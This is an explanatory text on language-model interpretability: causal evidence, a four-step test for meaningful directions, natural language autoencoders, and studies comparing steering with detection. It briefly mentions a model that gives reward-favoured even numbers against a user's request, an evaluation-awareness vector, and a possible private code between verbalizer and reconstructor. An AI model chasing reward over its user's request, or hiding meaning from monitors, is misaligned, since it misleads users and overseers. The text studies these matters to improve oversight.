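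The risk is therefore greatest for directions that someone has optimized to produce an effect, especially if they ruled out the obvious candidates first. Lee's features came from the codes of real sentences, which makes an entirely dormant direction less likely. But a large step can push a code beyond its usual range and activate something that ordinary sentences don't.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

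Joshi and colleagues place these problems in a standard framework from research on causation, which separates three kinds of question. A good answer at one level doesn't settle the next. For sentiment, the levels look like this:

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Does the amount of v in the hidden state predict whether the text is positive? | The layer contains information about sentiment |
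| Intervention | Does adding v make the output more positive on average? | Adding v changes sentiment under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would this negative review have been positive if the hidden state had been different and everything else the same? | This change would have altered this review |

Counterfactual questions are usually hard to answer because nobody can replay the past. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt again with the same random choices and a different hidden state, and see what the model would have written with that hidden state. To find out what it would have written if only the sentiment had been different, the researcher also needs to know which change to the hidden state alters sentiment and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues leave open when researchers can use patching to answer counterfactual questions about transformers.

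In this framework, a control handle for sentiment is a result at the level of intervention, meaning that the output becomes more positive as the step along v grows. The claim that v is the model's own sentiment variable is stronger, because it implies that other vectors with the same effect are worse candidates. Adding v may be enough to make a text positive even if the model normally writes positive texts in some other way.

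Joshi and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that would help show what a vector means. The vector should work on different kinds of text, and it should affect only the concept. Ideally, adding it should also change whatever the model computes from that concept in the right way. For example, if a model uses sentiment to predict whether a reviewer will return to a restaurant, adding the vector should change that prediction too, but not the model's output about the restaurant's location.

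Research papers often word their claims in ways that overlook this gap. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The estimate is rough because it depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without implying causation.

Some tasks require identifying a direction more precisely than others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding a small group of dimensions that together contain the concept, while changing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the elements within such a group.

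## Testing whether a direction has a clear meaning

The description of an interpretable direction has to predict both where the direction occurs and what moving along it does. A four-step test can check both predictions, whatever method produced the direction. Passing all four steps doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction, but most wrong descriptions fail at least one.

### Step one: describe the direction and test the description

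Start with a few thousand ordinary texts. For each text x with code h(x), compute the amount of the direction v:

a(x) = v · h(x) / ‖v‖

To test whether a direction has a clear meaning, a researcher can set aside half of the texts and pick some from the other half with high, low and intermediate values along the direction. A person or a language model then writes a sentence about what separates them.

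The texts at the low end of a direction matter as much as those at the high end. If the highest texts are all complaints about slow service in restaurants, the description could be "restaurants", "complaints" or "slow service". Praise for a restaurant among the lowest texts rules out "restaurants", and a complaint about cold soup rules out "complaints".

The description then has to let a reader predict where the direction is strong in texts that nobody has looked at yet. A person can check this for one direction, but an SAE supplies thousands, so researchers usually use a language model. They give the model the description and the new texts, but not the direction's measured strength in them, and the model predicts where the direction is strong. The automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

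In one version, the model guesses an amount sᵢ for each text, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real amounts aᵢ:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the real amounts, and 0 means they are no help.

A simpler version only asks whether each text fits the description:

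score = ½ (share of strong texts marked as fitting + share of weak texts marked as not fitting)

Suppose the direction is strong in ten of the new texts and weak in another ten. If the model marks nine of the strong texts and two of the weak ones as fitting, it has classified nine strong texts and eight weak ones correctly. The score is then ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Both versions test only how well the description predicts where the direction occurs, which is also the aspect of interpretability that Wang and colleagues scored in their 90 SAEs. A description can get a perfect score even if adding v to a code has no effect or a different effect from the one described.

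### Step two: move many sentences and ask judges what changed

To test a direction v, a tester can take about 50 starting sentences that differ in topic, length and structure, move each one along v by several step sizes, forward and backward, and decode the results. Judges who haven't seen the description of v then compare the sentences before and after and try to name the change.

Free answers are hard to score, so other judges can instead match five descriptions to edits from five directions. Guessing would get about 10 of 50 independent judgments right, so 20 correct answers would be strong evidence that the descriptions fit.

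The same judges should also see edits along random directions, because people readily find a theme in a few unrelated changes. Edits along coordinate directions, which change a single number in the code, are a second control. They show whether finding v achieved anything that picking an axis of the space would not.

A study of language VAEs compared principal components with coordinate directions and random directions, and found the principal components more interpretable. Finding principal components requires no labels, so this result is useful for anyone exploring a new latent space. Some components may still lack a clear meaning, and the outcome of any such comparison depends on how far the code is moved along each direction.

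Suppose the codes have a standard deviation of 3 along a principal component and 0.5 along a random direction. Moving two standard deviations means a distance of 6 along the component but only 1 along the random direction, which may not change the sentence. Moving a distance of 6 along both means moving 12 standard deviations along the random direction, and the decoder may produce gibberish. Either choice favors the principal component. Choosing distances that change about the same share of the words in both directions makes the comparison fairer.

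Coordinate directions in a VAE are also less arbitrary than they look. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* attributes this to the separate noise in each coordinate. Because of this noise, training tends to produce a decoder whose output changes in perpendicular directions when different coordinates change. Locally, this closely matches how principal component analysis chooses its axes. Coordinates can still do better or worse than principal components, because the argument applies to small neighborhoods of the space, while principal components describe all the codes at once.

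Single coordinates can be strong baselines in language models too. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the neurons in the feed-forward blocks of open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, in an amount that depends on the text. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, the two halves of the definition of an interpretable direction. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A resource-intensive method for finding directions should therefore outperform well-chosen neurons as well as random vectors.

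### Step three: check that other attributes stay still

A judge asked to name a change will usually name the most obvious one. If v makes requests polite and also moves them into the past tense, most judges will probably mention only the politeness. So this step needs a list of other attributes to measure before and after the edit, such as tense, topic, length and the people mentioned.

Some side effects are part of the intended change. "Could you please send me the file?" is longer than "Send me the file" because polite requests take more words. It helps to decide in advance which attributes may change, and to compare changes in the others with those produced by random directions that alter the same number of words.

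In *LangVAE and LangSpace*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) decoded ten points between "a primary schooler" and "a college student". The level of education rose as it should, through "a junior school" and "a high school" to "a college", but most of the texts also changed in an unplanned way, describing a school instead of a person.

LangSpace, Carvalho and colleagues' software for examining language VAEs, automates much of this testing. Its traversal probe takes starting sentences and a list of coordinates, changes each coordinate by various amounts, and returns a table with the original sentence, the coordinate, the distance and the decoded result. One published group of results includes "humans usually use gasoline", "humans use coal to make food" and "humans depend on pollinators for survival". All three are about things humans use or depend on, but it is hard to name a single change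 that leads from one to the next. Carvalho and colleagues present such groups as illustrations and report no test with judges.

LangSpace also computes disentanglement measures, which test whether each factor behind the texts has its own coordinate. They need texts with known factors, which in these experiments came from labels for semantic roles. Carvalho and colleagues reported three:

- z-diff uses pairs of texts that share one factor, such as the same subject, and differ in the others. It averages the absolute difference between the two codes, coordinate by coordinate, over many pairs. A linear classifier then has to work out from these averages which factor the pairs shared.
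- z-min-var takes a group of texts that share one factor and finds the coordinate that varies least among them, compared with its usual variation. It measures how well this coordinate identifies the shared factor.
- Informativeness measures how well a predictor can recover the factors from the whole code.

LangSpace can also compute the mutual information gap, which is large when one coordinate carries much more information about a factor than any other coordinate does.

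The first two measures depend on the choice of axes. Suppose a code has one coordinate for sentiment and one for length, and both vary equally. Two texts with the same sentiment might differ by (0, 2), and two texts with the same length by (2, 0), so a classifier can easily identify which factor each pair shares. After the 45-degree rotation from the earlier example, the absolute differences are (1.41, 1.41) in both cases, and the classifier does no better than chance. The rotation doesn't harm the sentiment direction itself, so a poor z-diff score is little evidence about whether a direction that doesn't lie along an axis has a clear meaning. The measure can be used on such a direction if the space is first rotated to make that direction an axis.

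Carvalho and colleagues trained VAEs on about 12,500 short science explanations, encoding each as 128 numbers. They combined three encoders (BERT, Flan-T5 and Stella) with four decoders (GPT-2, Qwen, Llama and Mistral), and trained each pair with and without role labels as extra input to the encoder. The table shows the best of the 24 models for reconstruction and for each disentanglement measure. Lower z-min-var scores are better, presumably because they are error rates.

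| Encoder and decoder | Role labels | BLEU | z-diff | z-min-var | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT and GPT-2 | Yes | 84 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| BERT and Llama | No | 65 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| BERT and Mistral | No | 81 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Flan-T5 and Llama | No | 74 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

No model was best on more than one measure, although three other models tied with the one in the second row on z-diff. The model that reconstructed sentences best had the worst z-diff of all 24, so good reconstruction does not show that a model's coordinates are disentangled. Adding role labels improved reconstruction for nine of the twelve pairs, and the three exceptions all used Mistral. It improved all three disentanglement measures for only three pairs.

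The differences are small and may be partly luck. Carvalho and colleagues evaluated the models on 200 sentences, some of them from the training data, and report one figure per model. In the image experiments of Locatello and colleagues, the random seed alone could change disentanglement scores considerably. Carvalho and colleagues also don't report what guessing would score, so it's hard to say whether a z-diff of 0.62 is good.

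Plots can also give a different impression from the scores. With BERT and Llama, the role labels separated sentences about water from sentences about animals more clearly in a two-dimensional plot. Two of the measures also improved, but z-diff fell from 0.62 to 0.59.

### Step four: check the whole range and new kinds of text

A description can fit only the texts at one end of a direction. A researcher can check this by dividing the unseen texts into five bands by their position along the direction, then calculating the share of each band that fits the description. For "polite requests", shares of 2%, 10%, 35%, 70% and 95% from the lowest band to the highest would be a good result. Shares of 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 95% would mean that something else distinguishes the lower bands.

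The low end of a direction needs its own description. Texts that score low on a politeness direction could be rude, or they could be weather reports and recipes that contain no requests. If they are rude, moving a request backward along the direction should plausibly make it ruder, but if they are just unrelated to politeness, the description gives no reason to expect any particular change.

The edits need the same check, because their effect may change with distance, and a large step can end in one of the holes that Xu and colleagues found. It helps to record the range of values that ordinary texts take along the direction and to mark any edit that goes beyond it. If an edit outside that range produces a nonsensical sentence, the cause may be a fault in the space, but nonsense within the range is evidence against the description of the direction.

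Testing a description on new kinds of text often shows that it is too broad. Suppose someone finds a direction in restaurant reviews and calls it "positive sentiment". If happy emails about a promotion score low on it, "praise for food" may be a better name. The direction can still have a clear meaning, but the new name has to pass the earlier steps on texts that weren't used to choose it.

### Three ways to get a good score by mistake

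Describing a direction from only its strongest examples is a common cause of false positives. Suppose a direction is present in 1,000 texts. The 50 texts where it is strongest are polite requests, and the other 950 are cake recipes. If both the description and the test use only the strongest texts, "polite requests" gets a perfect score. If the test draws evenly from all 1,000, only 5% of the texts with the direction fit the description, and the score is ½(0.05 + 1) = 0.525, barely better than guessing.

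A label can also be too general and still pass the test. Suppose a direction tracks complaints about service, but its label is "restaurant reviews". If the weak texts in the test are news articles, the label still scores 1. If they are positive restaurant reviews, the label fits both the strong and weak texts, and the score drops to 0.5. The weak texts should therefore be as similar to the strong ones as possible.

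Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, apply this idea to descriptions of hidden states. They use pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and ask a language model that sees only a description who lent the book. Their measure is

log [p(correct answer | description of the right text) / p(correct answer | description of the similar text)]

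A description that mentions only the lending of a book scores 0, because it is equally useful for both texts.

The third false positive is harder to notice because the description does predict where the direction is strong. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features can get high automated interpretability scores even when the language model has random weights instead of trained ones. A likely reason is that a random network's hidden states still carry information about the input word. The word "bank" enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers turn it into similar hidden states. An SAE can then find a direction for "bank", and the description "the word 'bank'" will accurately predict where that direction is strong.

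A description of a direction can be true of the texts without showing what the model learned in training. Running the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights shows how much of the score remains without training. A direction for sarcasm that scores 0.85 in the trained model and 0.55 in the random one is much better evidence of learning than a direction for "bank" that scores 0.95 in both.

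### Natural language autoencoders

Each of these tests requires someone to come up with a description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026, generates descriptions of hidden states automatically. It converts a vector to text and back to a vector, the reverse of a text autoencoder, so its latent code is a few short paragraphs of English.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the language model they want to study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation z of at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ. The training objective is to minimize the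 squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always answering with h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received such a vector as input. Both copies therefore begin by learning from summaries that another model wrote of the texts behind the hidden states. This brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

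Researchers can also test an NLA's explanation by editing it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They then reconstructed a hidden state from the original explanation and another from the edited one, and used the difference between the two states as a steering vector.

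With a large enough step, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd. The vector may also simply have promoted the word "mouse", which appeared in the edited explanation. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a vector that led to more odd answers than a random vector did, although the edit added no request for odd numbers.

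NLAs describe whole hidden states, but comparing explanations with and without a steering vector can help interpret a direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a vector computed from a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matching prompt that did not. On all six sets of questions, adding the vector increased the share of responses whose explanations mentioned an evaluation, and subtracting it reduced that share. These results agree with the vector's intended meaning, but a harder test would be to have someone who didn't know that meaning work it out from the explanations.

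### Why good reconstruction does not make the words true

The training objective rewards an explanation when the reconstructor produces the right vector from it. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, it doesn't require the text to be readable or to relate to the content of the hidden state. The two copies could in principle develop a private code.

Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean rather than on a private code. These checks don't show that the explanations are accurate, because a false statement remains false when it is paraphrased or translated.

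Many explanations contain false details. One explanation described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that doesn't appear in it. Such a detail can still bring the reconstructed vector closer to the original, because the name belongs to the right subject. General claims about a text's theme were correct more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred in the explanations for several neighboring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once.

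Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model that read only the explanation picked the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. Yet between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations had no support in the text or contradicted it. For example, one text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but the three names it gave were invented.

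These percentages probably overstate how often an explanation is wrong about the model. The judge compares each claim with the text up to that point, and the line about the carrot doesn't mention a rabbit. A correct claim about the planned rhyme could therefore count as unsupported, though this doesn't account for the invented names.

Better reconstruction does not reliably reduce false or unsupported claims. In Anthropic's experiments, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages both became more common as the FVE rose. The models and the judges differed, which may explain the disagreement. The explanations did become more specific. On the measure that uses pairs like the sentences about Alice and Bob, the description of the right text at first typically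 made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the other description did. After a few hundred training updates, it typically made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes sufficient explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is sufficient if the reconstructor can recover the hidden state from it. It is faithful if the hidden state plays the role in producing the output that the explanation describes. Reconstruction tests only sufficiency. Testing faithfulness requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies, as in the rhyme experiment.

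Deleting or reversing one claim at a time doesn't fully solve this either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but results for individual claims were noisy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how much reconstruction drops when a claim is reversed, and describes cases where reconstruction depends on wording that says something false. A large drop shows that the reconstructor uses the claim, but the claim may still be false.

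A true description can also fail to improve the reconstruction score. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely hidden states that point right, left, up and down, each with length 1. The reconstructor must also output a vector of length 1. If it always outputs "right", its squared errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. Now suppose it is given the correct explanation that the state is horizontal. Only right and left remain, and the errors for "right" are 0 and 4. The average is still 2, even though the explanation ruled out half of the possibilities.

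An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state along with the explanation. If the noisy copy is about equally close to "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now lets the reconstructor choose "right", so the explanation earns a reward. In three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. Flow-NLA still rewards text for predicting the hidden state, even if the text is false.

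An NLA explanation is therefore best treated as a candidate description and tested with the four steps. It can suggest ideas that researchers might not otherwise think to test. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they later found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

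Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to monitor hidden states directly, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. But Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating hidden states into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

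## Experiments that compared control with interpretability

Researchers who measured control and interpretability separately have found anything from no link between them to correlations of about 0.9. Much of this spread arises because some compared whole SAEs, while others compared single features, methods for finding a direction, or concepts. Most of them also measured only one half of interpretability, namely how well someone can tell from a text or a hidden state that the direction or concept is present.

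### Ninety sparse autoencoders

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. For each model, they trained five SAE architectures at six levels of sparsity. The architectures differ mainly in how they set most features to zero. The SAEs ranged from about 50 to about 820 active features per token, out of roughly 16,000.

Each SAE received two scores, both averaged over 100 of its features. For the automated interpretability score, a language model described each feature from 15 passages and then predicted which of 14 new passages contained the feature. The steering score used the AxBench metric, which runs from 0 to 2.

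To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's rank coefficient:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

The 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs, and τ was 0.298. If there are no ties and the two rankings agree on a share p of the pairs, then p − (1 − p) = 0.298, so p = 0.649. The more interpretable SAE was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The confidence interval for τ runs from 0.16 to 0.42, which corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs.

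The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. The last column converts τ in the same way.

| Active features per token | τ | Pairs in which the more interpretable SAE steered better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so chance could easily produce values between about −0.37 and 0.37. Only the first row is clearly outside that range. The average of the six rows is 0.17, and its confidence interval just includes zero. Some of the overall link may therefore come from sparsity. Descriptions worked best for sparse SAEs. If those SAEs also steer better for some other reason, a comparison that mixes sparsity levels will show a link between the two scores.

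The interpretability test also changes with sparsity. Ten of the 14 test passages were random stretches of 21 tokens. The average feature is active on about 0.3% of tokens in the sparsest SAEs and about 5% in the densest. If the activity were spread evenly, about 6% of random passages would contain the feature in the sparsest SAEs and 66% in the densest. A language model that marked no passages would then be right about two thirds of the time for the sparsest SAEs and a quarter of the time for the densest. It's hard to say how much this affected the table, but the scores in the top and bottom rows probably aren't quite comparable.

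### What the averages can hide

An average over 100 features says little about any one of them. In this invented example, each SAE has two features:

| | Interpretability | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE A, feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| SAE A, feature 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| SAE B, feature 1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| SAE B, feature 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

SAE A averages 0.8 for interpretability and 0.4 for steering, compared with 0.6 and 0.1 for the other SAE. But within each SAE, the more interpretable feature steers worse. Choosing a feature from a given SAE requires a comparison within that SAE, which a τ of 0.298 between SAEs doesn't provide.

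The two scores are also not independent. The judge checks the steered text for the concept named in the feature's description, and that description comes from passages in which the feature was active. A bad description can therefore lower both scores. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that a feature labeled as mentions of tennis produced text about other sports. A judge looking for tennis would mark this as a failure, even if the feature were excellent at steering text toward sports in general. We should therefore expect some positive correlation between the scores because of how the experiment is designed.

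Noise in the steering scores has the opposite effect, because it weakens any measured link between interpretability and control. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* also reports that a feature for the health effects of coffee steered well at a factor of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8. Wang and colleagues tried six step sizes per feature, so they could easily have missed such a narrow range.

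### Selecting the features that steer

Wang and colleagues suspected that many features hardly steer at all and that these obscured the relation. They looked for the useful ones by measuring how much each feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. They gave the model the words "From my experience," and amplified one feature by a factor of 10. With p for the probability of the most likely next token, the change is

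Δ = −log p(after) + log p(before)

If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, Δ is −1.39. The candidates were features with a large positive or negative Δ. The table compares the average steering scores with those from no selection and from selection by output score, an earlier criterion Arad and colleagues proposed.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
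| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score. The figures in the table imply about 30%, perhaps because 52.5% is an average of the percentage improvements for individual SAEs. Part of the gain may also be due to luck, because the researchers formed several sets of features for each SAE, some of them very small, and kept the set that steered best.

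According to the paper's abstract, the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after this selection. But the reported correlation (τ = −0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero) is between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not its usefulness after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.1 to 0.3. The first SAE is better both before and after selection, but it gained 100% while the second gained 200%. If the first is also more interpretable, then interpretability still goes with better steering after selection, even though it goes with a smaller gain.

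This analysis still used each SAE's average interpretability score, not the scores of the selected features. So the result shows that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection. It doesn't show whether the best features for steering are hard to describe, or whether more interpretable SAEs still steer better when every SAE uses its best features.

Correlating interpretability with the steering scores after selection would answer the second of these questions, but the result could be misleading. Selecting for strong steering can make the SAEs' steering scores more alike, and a narrower range of scores weakens a correlation. If selection halves the spread in steering scores, a correlation of 0.45 falls to about 0.24, even though the underlying relation hasn't changed.

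### Features that detect words and features that produce them

Arad and colleagues compared individual SAE features using the logit lens. This method takes a vector from inside a language model and applies the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. Applying it to a feature's direction gives a list of tokens that the feature should promote, of which they kept the top 20.

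A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature strongly. They then found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and computed

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus the value without the intervention. If amplifying a feature makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, and "hair" was very unlikely before, the score is about 0.8.

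One experiment covered 6,800 features, 100 from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

The input score measures only whether a feature is active on the same words that it promotes, so these results don't show that features with a clear meaning fail to steer. For example, the feature that made the model write about hair would have a clear meaning but an input score of 0 if it were active just before hair comes up. Low input scores are expected in late layers because those layers determine the next word, which is usually different from the current one.

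The output score is still useful for choosing features. Without filtering, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. For features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Removing features at random made no significant difference. The test is somewhat circular because the output score and the count use the same 20 words.

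A test on AxBench, where a language model judges the text, avoids the problem. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score in Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare with the lower SAE scores published by AxBench, 0.191 and 0.140.

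They also conclude that SAEs can now compete with supervised methods. But each concept in this test had one feature, so dropping a feature seems to have dropped its concept from the average too. The published scores of the other methods cover all the concepts, and a supervised method might also score better if it could leave out the ones it handles badly. The experiment is better evidence that the output score works as a filter than that SAEs can compete with supervised methods.

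The few features with high scores on both measures weren't ideal for steering either. One was active on "contact" and had "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it filled the text with "lenses". Such features often produced words that commonly go with the concept instead of the concept itself, much as the feature for "primary" produced "school".

Later work suggests that no current method of ranking features is fully reliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes several selection methods, but adding more of a method's top-ranked features to the edit did not consistently improve steering for any of them. Some highly ranked features had little effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

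In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predicted steerability from the SAE's weights alone, without running the language model, by measuring how crowded the space around each feature's direction is. On Gemma 2, this measure had a rank correlation of up to 0.55 in magnitude with the amount of steering a feature needed for a fixed effect. On Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was 0.27, and on Qwen3-8B the measure predicted only whether a feature would respond at all. So steerability is partly related to a feature's position among the other features, which a description of the texts that activate it would not cover.

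### Detection and steering in AxBench

AxBench gives each method the same concepts and tests it on both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 144 training texts per concept for the methods that need them. The detection test included hard cases where a related word is used in a different sense.

In the table, detection is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Steering is scored from 0 to 2. Both are averages over the four layers.

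| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Principal component of differences between texts | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
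| Principal component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods show no statistically significant difference in detection, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. The probe's poor result fits the example with sentiment and length, in which the best weights for reading moved a review mostly along the wrong axis. Without the written instruction, eight methods remain, which form 28 pairs. The better detector also steered better in 17 of those pairs, or 61%. That is close to the 65% for the SAEs, although with only eight methods the agreement may be a coincidence.

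The two SAE rows are the most direct comparison, because both use features from the same list. Choosing the feature that best detects the concept in labeled texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. An SAE uses one column of weights to measure a feature and a different one to add it, so a feature can detect a concept perfectly without providing a good direction for steering.

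The vector trained only to steer had the lowest steering score, 0.026. Wu and colleagues fixed the length of the other learned vectors but not of this one, so a length limit can't explain its low score.

ReFT-r1 shows that one vector can both detect a concept and steer text toward it, so a gap between the two abilities is not inevitable. During training, the method measures how much of the vector is present in the text and adds the vector in proportion to that amount. The training objective rewards responses that contain the concept and measurements that stay low on most tokens. ReFT-r1 detects concepts as well as a probe does and steers far better than other methods that add a vector, though still much less well than a written instruction.

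### An earlier comparison from 2024

Before AxBench, much steering research focused on truthfulness, and the most accurate probes had seemed to steer best. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) also studied humor, creativity, quality and appropriateness. They used logistic regression, mean differences and principal components to find directions in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models, with 512 examples per concept.

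Truthfulness was easy to steer, but humor could be steered only after extensive tuning. Across the concepts, the most accurate probes were not necessarily the best for steering. The clearest failure was appropriateness, defined as answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Logistic regression detected it with about 90% accuracy in the later layers of the Llama chat model, but the steering vectors could not move the model toward it. They instead affected compliance, meaning whether the model answered at all.

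This may be because appropriate behavior is defined as answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. A probe uses hidden states that reflect both the request and the response, so it can detect whether they fit together. A fixed vector is the same for every request. If its main effect is to make answers more likely, it will improve responses to harmless requests and worsen responses to harmful ones. Politeness doesn't have this problem, since the same change suits nearly every email.

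The models are old and small, so the ranking of concepts may not hold for newer models. But both AxBench and Sadeghi and Becker later reported the same finding about probes, using other models and concepts.

### When readability does predict steering

In contrast to these results, a study by Billa from April 2026 found that readability predicted steering, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Billa measured readability with the logit lens, this time applied to hidden states. At each layer, Billa treated the hidden state as if it were the last one, converted it to token scores with the model's own output matrix, and checked whether the correct answer scored highest of all tokens in the vocabulary. Readability is the share of prompts for which it did.

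The main test used 24 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each concept, Billa computed a mean-difference vector between the prompts with each answer, added it to the prompts with the non-target answer, and measured how much the probability of the target word rose. Some of the results for Gemma-2-2B follow, each at the layer where the value was highest.

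| Concept | Readability | Rise in the target word's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant or animal | 49% | 0.038 |
| Europe or Asia | 41% | 0.198 |
| Metal or wood | 38% | 0.167 |
| Even or odd | 27% | 0.006 |
| Positive or negative | 13% | 0.019 |
| Ancient or modern | 0% | 0.000 |

Even in this study, an ordinary probe's accuracy did not predict where steering would work. On broader sets of prompts, such as arithmetic and geography, trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

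A hidden state in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, and a probe may use any combination of them that separates two groups of prompts. Later layers may ignore that combination or turn it into something else. The logit lens can't choose its weights. It reads a concept only if the concept already lies along directions that the model converts into the right word. Near the end of the network, the effect of adding a vector d to a hidden state h is roughly

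scores(h + d) ≈ scores(h) + scores(d)

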